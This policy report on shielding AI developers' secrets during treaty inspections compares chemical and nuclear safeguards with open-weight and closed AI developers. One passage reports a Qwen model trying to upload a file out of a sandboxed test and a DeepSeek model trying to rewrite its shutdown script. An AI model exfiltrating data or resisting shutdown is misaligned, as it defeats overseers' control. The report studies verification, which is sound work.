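The U.S. Code fills this gap by making the US government liable. A company can seek compensation if an inspector's actions amount to taking its property. It must first give a year's notice, during which the government looks for a diplomatic remedy. If the company then presents enough evidence to support its claim when unrebutted, the government has to disprove the claim. The court considers the value of the information and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

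The law also imposes sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose leak made the government liable, and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged it. Sanctions on a foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak last at least five years, although the president can waive them.

This would ease AI developers' problem of proving that an idea has leaked, but the government could pay for techniques that rivals had discovered independently. In the earlier example, a complete training recipe saved a rival about $400 million on one run. A government that had to cover losses of that size would have good reason to keep inspectors from reading recipes.

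### Measuring nuclear material around a hidden process

Nuclear inspectors mostly count material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for inspections in countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. It requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, but it can give specific information to its Board of Governors, which represents member states, when the board needs it. This restriction is a better model for AI declarations than the OPCW's routine sharing.

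If a state considers some design information particularly sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to examine it on the state's own premises. The agency gets no copy, but the state must keep the information available for further examination. Routine inspectors can enter only agreed "strategic points" and consult agreed records. A state can also ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive process step. Inspectors can then measure what crosses its boundary without studying the step itself.

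Suppose a plant receives 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, of which 0.711%, or 71.1 kilograms, is uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. The plant ships 1,085 kilograms of reactor fuel material containing 4.5% uranium-235 and has 8,915 kilograms left over containing 0.25%. The fuel material contains 48.8 kilograms of uranium-235 and the leftover material contains 22.3, which add up to the original 71.1. The inspectors have accounted for the material without learning how the plant separated it. In practice their measurements have errors, so the IAEA reports how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

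However, an account can balance even if the plant has broken the rules. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and remove it, and the declared uranium would still add up. The state might also have another plant that it never declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the original system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

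That failure led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. An IAEA committee worked on it in 1996 and 1997 (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*). Wider access put more secrets at risk, so Article 7 of the model protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, prevent the spread of knowledge useful for weapons, or meet safety and security requirements. Managed access must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

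An AI treaty would probably face the same pressure to expand. If it began with narrow access and inspectors then missed a serious violation, governments would demand broader access. They would be wise to agree in advance how to protect secrets during the more intrusive inspections that might follow.

### Inside a centrifuge hall

Gas centrifuge plants are the closest nuclear equivalent to a frontier AI data centre, because their technology is valuable, secret and usable for civilian or military purposes. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the edge, leaving the gas closer to the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine separates the atoms only slightly, so operators connect many machines in groups called cascades. The same equipment can make reactor fuel or the highly enriched uranium used in weapons.

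Inspectors at a centrifuge enrichment plant might miss weapons-grade production if they never entered the cascade halls, but a close look inside could teach them how to build better centrifuges. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disputes, including over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes two and a half years of intensive study.

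Even allies found it hard to agree. Walker found that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch, their partners in a joint enrichment project, would make a separate deal with inspectors for the plant at Almelo. American and Chinese negotiators would start with far less trust than these allies did.

The participants eventually agreed that inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls at random times. The operator had to let them in within two hours of a request. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009) explains that two hours was long enough to protect proprietary information but too short to remove all evidence of illegal production. Inspectors would also use seals that show tampering and instruments that measure uranium without taking a sample.

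Two hours would be far too long at a data centre if the inspectors had no earlier records, because staff could stop a prohibited training run and delete its files in minutes. The IAEA has since added environmental sampling, which can detect traces of uranium left by a plant, but a deleted file leaves no such traces. The evidence would have to exist before the inspectors arrived, in the form of hash commitments and sealed power records. With those in place, giving staff two hours to clear their desks and screens would do little harm.

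The centrifuge rules are also dated. Laughter reports that by 2009, safeguards experts and plant operators were working on an update because the approach needed too much labour at the larger new plants. China, France, Brazil and Iran also had centrifuge technology but hadn't taken part in the original project.

More recently, Urenco, the British-German-Dutch enrichment company, set aside a decommissioned centrifuge plant at Capenhurst in England for testing verification technology and training people to use it. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* describes the project as a collaboration between the IAEA and the British, Dutch, German and US governments. AI developers could similarly set aside an old data centre and a retired model, so that foreign inspectors could practise without access to current secrets.

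### Have inspectors leaked secrets?

An employee committed the best-known theft of centrifuge designs. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* reports that A. Q. Khan stole them from Urenco while working there in the 1970s and took them to Pakistan, which developed two types of centrifuge from them. He later passed designs and parts to Iran. A stolen design can do great damage, but keeping inspectors out would not have prevented this theft.

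In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. That inspectorate was separate from the IAEA and the OPCW, but the reports described what a country would fear most about admitting a rival's inspectors. Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of letting confidential information about the Iranian nuclear programme reach Iran's enemies.

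Outsiders can't easily judge how often inspectors leak commercial secrets, because inspectorates keep their findings confidential and a company may never learn that a competitor's improvement began with something an inspector saw. The U.S. Code's *Annual report on inspections* provision helps a little by requiring the government to report on chemical inspections in the United States, including any possible industrial espionage and how many inspectors the government barred.

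States have at least accepted the risk. Baker notes that nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker also finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but that finding concerns how well they caught violations, so it isn't evidence that inspectors kept every secret.

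Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) lists commercial confidentiality among the disputes, along with biodefence and export controls. Governments had accepted the chemical treaty's promise to take every precaution to protect confidential information, but almost the same words in the draft protocol didn't settle the argument over biotechnology.

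Daley illustrates the difficulty with a fermenter that could be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a building full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. He places AI somewhere between biotechnology and missile silos. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may do commercial, scientific and military work.

### Centrifuge designs and production figures

Under a compute limit, the chip-hours a developer has used are like a production figure. Inspectors need that number, and it reveals little about the developer's methods. Architecture, training code, hyperparameters and the choices behind a data mixture are more like a centrifuge design, because they determine how much a developer gets from its equipment.

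Governments also have reasons to keep such designs away from inspectors. The Hexapartite project aimed in part to reduce the risk of inspectors acquiring sensitive technology, which could help another country build a weapon. Similarly, a training recipe leaked through treaty inspections could make violations easier by helping somebody train a dangerous model with fewer chips, at a site that would be harder to find.

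| AI secret | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Enriched uranium, the product that inspectors control | Someone can copy weights without reducing the original |
| Data mixture | The recipe for a chemical product | A treaty might ban some of the ingredients |
| Training code | Centrifuge design | Re-execution requires the code itself |
| Hyperparameters | Process settings, such as temperature and pressure | The list is short enough to memorise |
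| Architecture | Centrifuge design and the layout of a cascade | The weights file reveals much of it |
| Compute schedule | Production figures for past runs, a production plan for future ones | A used chip-hour leaves nothing to weigh |

Some verification can happen entirely at a site's boundary. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. A cap on the data leaving a data centre works similarly. But a missile is hard to disguise, while a developer could encrypt stolen or prohibited weights and send them out in small pieces.

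The comparison fails when a treaty regulates how models are trained. If it prohibits training on certain biological data, inspectors have to search the data. If a developer claims that certain code produced a model, inspectors have to run the code. Similarly, inspectors could hardly enforce a nuclear treaty's ban on one centrifuge design if every machine were covered. Capability claims also require a different kind of judgement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is conclusive, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

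For such claims, the rule that inspectors must not record irrelevant secrets isn't enough, because the relevant information is itself secret. Daley wants a monitoring system that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the system collected, kept and passed on. An approved machine that releases only a verdict is an attempt to do this. Daley warns that nobody yet knows whether a determined state could defeat this separation, and that data which seems harmless today may reveal more when future AI systems analyse it.

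## How does exposure differ between closed, open-weight and state-backed developers?

Some AI developers have already published large parts of their process, so an inspector can't leak those parts. Inspection rules for centrifuge plants, by contrast, assume that the owner keeps the process secret. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing models into closed, open-weight and open source tiers. Developers in the open source tier publish the data and training recipe as well as the weights. Many people also call open-weight models "open source", so "fully open" is a clearer name for this tier. A state-backed developer can be in any of the three tiers.

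### What each kind of developer has published

Anthropic is a closed developer. Customers can question its Claude models but, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, users of closed models can't learn the architecture or how training went. Anthropic keeps all six kinds of secret, apart from a broad summary of its training data and occasional announcements about its plans. One announcement gave away part of its compute schedule, by letting competitors know roughly when its next pretraining run should begin. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic had postponed the run from November to January to improve its safeguards.

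DeepSeek publishes far more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company's technical report on a family of open-weight models, describes the larger model, V4-Pro, in enough detail for a competent team to build the same network. V4-Pro has 61 layers, each 7,168 numbers wide. Most of its parameters belong to groups called experts. Each layer has 384 experts, six of which process any given token, plus one more that processes every token. The report also gives training hyperparameters, including a learning rate that peaks at 2.0 × 10^-4 and ends at a tenth of that, and a batch size that grows to 94.4 million tokens.

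The report also includes know-how that a closed developer would probably guard. Training was sometimes unstable, and DeepSeek's engineers found that it helped to choose the experts for each token using a slightly older copy of the network. This makes training about 20% slower, so their software does it only when training becomes unstable. They say they don't fully understand why it works. An inspector could remember the method after reading about it once, but couldn't leak it because DeepSeek has already published it.

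DeepSeek reveals much less about its data. The report gives the total (33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro) and lists categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but not their proportions. It describes the training software at length but does not include the code base.

A fully open project fills these gaps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical release, for a model with 16 billion parameters that its developers trained on AMD chips. The release includes checkpoints from every major stage of training, the configurations, the data mixtures and the training code. The best-known project of this kind is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit. Its data licence lets anyone redistribute the material with attribution. In *SwaFlow* (2026), for example, another team used the Olmo 3 data to train a different type of language model, and published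 the order of the data so that others can regenerate the training data for any step.

| Secret | Anthropic's Claude models | DeepSeek's V4-Pro | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secret | Published | Published |
| Data mixture | Secret, apart from a broad summary | Categories published, proportions secret | Published |
| Training code | Secret | Described | Published |
| Hyperparameters | Secret | Main values published | Published |
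| Architecture | Secret | Published | Published |
| Compute schedule | Mostly secret | Future runs secret | Future runs may be private |

Fully open developers have less to lose commercially. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter base model was the best fully open model of its size and came within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and programming. But V4-Pro has 50 times as many parameters. No frontier developer has published everything, so fully open projects can't show how much a company like Anthropic would lose by doing so.

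### What publication does for an inspector

Publishing a model's weights makes claims about its capabilities much easier to check. An inspectorate can download the weights and, on its own computers, remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and test it with questions the developer can't see. It doesn't need the developer's permission or a jointly guarded machine.

Outsiders already test open-weight models. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and 12% with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The filters run on the developer's servers and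 don't come with the downloaded file, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for a published model.

Published weights don't let inspectors verify how much compute a developer used for training. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and its developer declared 33 trillion training tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, nearly ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the weights file, but the token count is only the developer's claim. If a developer trained the same network on 50 trillion tokens and declared 33 trillion, the true compute would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the file would have the same size and shape. Inspectors would still have to count chip-hours to check the claim.

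Even a fully open release usually can't be checked exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. Donaghy and colleagues built OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, to solve this problem. Their software makes every type of chip add numbers in the same order and treat very small numbers the same way. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, and it keeps the data in the same order however many machines share the work. An auditor can then replay any step of a large distributed run on a single ordinary computer and get identical bits.

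One computer couldn't replay the whole run in a reasonable time, so the plan is for many auditors to certify individual steps until every step is covered. Full coverage matters because a few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and random sampling could miss them.

The same software could be even more useful for closed developers. A trusted cluster with few chips could replay part of a run that used thousands, without the rounding disputes that make re-execution difficult. But the developer would have to adopt the software before training began and accept any loss of speed. The difference in scale is also large, since V4-Pro is about a thousand times larger than OPEN-1B.

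Publishing weights also rules out some kinds of verification. The developer can no longer claim that copies exist only at listed sites, or that every user runs the agreed safeguards. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a group other than DeepSeek further trained all the parameters in the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. If governments later decided that V4 was too dangerous, DeepSeek couldn't recall those copies or the models that others had built from them. Any check that might prevent a release has to happen while the weights are still secret, when an open-weight developer needs the same protection as a closed one.

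### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act already exempts developers from preparing the documentation that others keep for the AI Office and for companies building on their models, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law because, as the Act's preamble explains, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data. DeepSeek's report is consistent with this.

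The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this category once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, V4-Pro's pretraining comes to 97% of that. Post-training would need to add only 3 × 10^23 FLOP to pass that threshold, and the rule also omits the compute used to compare tokens in long texts. DeepSeek probably couldn't rely on the exemption for V4-Pro, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure.

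The European Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that require payment or restrict commercial use. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) describes a plan to charge large commercial users of an open-weight model a share of the revenue they earn from it. Such a model would fail the EU's test, although an inspector could download and examine it as easily as a free one. A better test for a treaty would be whether inspectors can get the complete file and run whatever tests they like.

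### Open developers that close

A developer's category can change quickly. On 3 August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Alibaba said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active for each token. On 16 November, it launched Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion parameters, but kept the weights closed. Stan notes that this was a change from earlier Qwen flagships.

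Overseas customers pay a quarter less per token for the new model than Alibaba charged for Qwen3.8-Max at launch. A rival might want to know whether a better design or just a thinner profit margin made this possible, but it can no longer look in the weights for clues.

The change also makes safety claims harder to check. Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's cyberattack skills, while keeping data for defensive work. With open weights, outsiders could at least fine-tune the model to see how much offensive ability remained. Now they have to rely on Alibaba's service and statements, and an inspectorate would need an approved machine to run the same tests or search the training data.

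DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it has made publication conditional. Under a policy of 3 December 2026, it approves online service and weight release separately. According to ChinaTechNews, the company compares each model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open one in an area can follow the standard procedure, but one that matches or beats it needs extra safeguards and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven members. If the model also matches leading closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after finding a safety margin below its critical thresholds. It will test every candidate without its server-side filters.

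The lower tiers depend on what competitors have released, so once another company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's may drop into the easiest tier without becoming any safer. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when they conflict with business interests. An inspectorate could test whether the margin exists, but it would need access before release.

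### When the state is both host and owner

A government that hosts an inspection usually acts as an intermediary between the inspectors and the developer. If it also owns part of the developer or uses its models for defence, it has more to hide and more at stake in the inspection.

DeepSeek's ownership shows how hard it can be to judge a state's influence over a developer. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says that state investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) the company raised in its second funding round, up from 2% in the first. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* names China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors and reports that the partnership through which they invested holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. The state's second-round stake is therefore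 just under 5% of the company. These investors get no votes, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, although a national AI fund invested outside the non-voting structure in the first round.

The Chinese government has more power over DeepSeek through the law than through share ownership. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreign customers' use of a model through an API. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft would grant automatic licences for open-source releases, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

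A foreign inspector who sent questions to a model in China would be doing roughly what the draft lets any customer do. Loading unpublished weights into a verification centre abroad would look much more like a restricted export, so the approved machine would probably have to be in China. A treaty would then need to settle whether letting foreigners help build and guard the machine counted as a transfer of technology.

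The draft also shows how commercial and military secrets merge. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. If a company fine-tunes its commercial model for a defence ministry, the two models will share an architecture, most of their training code and a starting set of weights. An inspector who studied the commercial model would therefore learn a lot about the military one. The company's total chip-hours could also reveal how much military work it did. A government could use a small military project as an excuse to keep inspectors away from the whole company.

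If military models ran in a physically separate data centre, inspectors could count its chips and cap its outgoing data without examining the models, while the commercial site stayed open to fuller checks. A compute limit could still cover both sites, but a capability limit could do so only if the government let an approved machine test the military models too.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance open source with security and control, and points out that President Xi Jinping called for both in July. The same month, the government talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models and increasing penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

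State ownership is more direct in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in 2025, and a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government develops the Falcon models. The United States government has controlled developers more through law than through ownership, as when it used export controls against Anthropic. So no country's developers are fully independent of their government, and a treaty that singled out "state-backed" companies would lead to disputes over which companies count.

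State-backed developers can also be open. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has published the weights of many Falcon models. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a fully open project, acknowledges a grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. An inspector would have more trouble with a government that depended on a model for defence than with one that had paid for a public research project.

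When the state hosting an inspection also owns the developer, some of the usual protections stop working. The developer would have to seek compensation for a leaked secret from its own owner, and employees who reported a violation would be accusing their own government. Inspectors should therefore rely more on evidence they can measure, such as chip counts and sealed power records, and less on documents the host has approved.

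### One access rule or several?

The same treaty rule would expose closed developers the most. If every developer of a large model had to put its weights, architecture, hyperparameters, training code and samples of its data into an approved machine, Anthropic would risk revealing all five, none of which it has published. DeepSeek would mainly risk revealing its data mixture and training code, and Olmo's developers would risk nothing.

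Counting secrets exaggerates the difference in exposure between open-weight and closed developers. A company that has published its weights and architecture still has a next model as secret as any other developer's. It may also depend more on its data mixture to stay ahead, so a leak of that one item could erase much of its remaining advantage.

A treaty could instead exempt open-weight developers from some inspections. The inspectorate would then not have to guard files that anyone can download, which matters when qualified inspectors are scarce. The exemption would also reward companies whose models outsiders can examine. But many leading open-weight developers are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so the US government might see it as a concession to China. The Chinese government could answer that American companies chose secrecy and should accept the consequences.

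A company could earn an exemption from inspection by publishing one model's weights while keeping a stronger model to itself, as Alibaba's switch to a closed flagship suggests. OpenAI has published gpt-oss-120B but is still mainly a closed developer. Exempting companies would also give developers a reason to publish a dangerous model to avoid inspection, and nobody could undo the release.

It would be better to exempt published items and hold every developer to the same claims. If the published weights matched the registered hash, inspectors could test them on ordinary computers. Unpublished data would still go into the approved machine, and every developer's chip-hours would count towards the compute limit. An item's exemption would begin the day it was published, after any checks the treaty required before release. If an owner decided to publish less, its next model would have fewer exempt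 items.

Closed developers would still put more secrets at risk under this rule. They could reduce the difference by publishing weights, but a treaty meant to control dangerous models shouldn't push them to, because published weights can't be recalled. It could instead offer lighter inspections to developers that trained with reproducible software and handed over hash commitments throughout the run, since both would make checks faster and more reliable.
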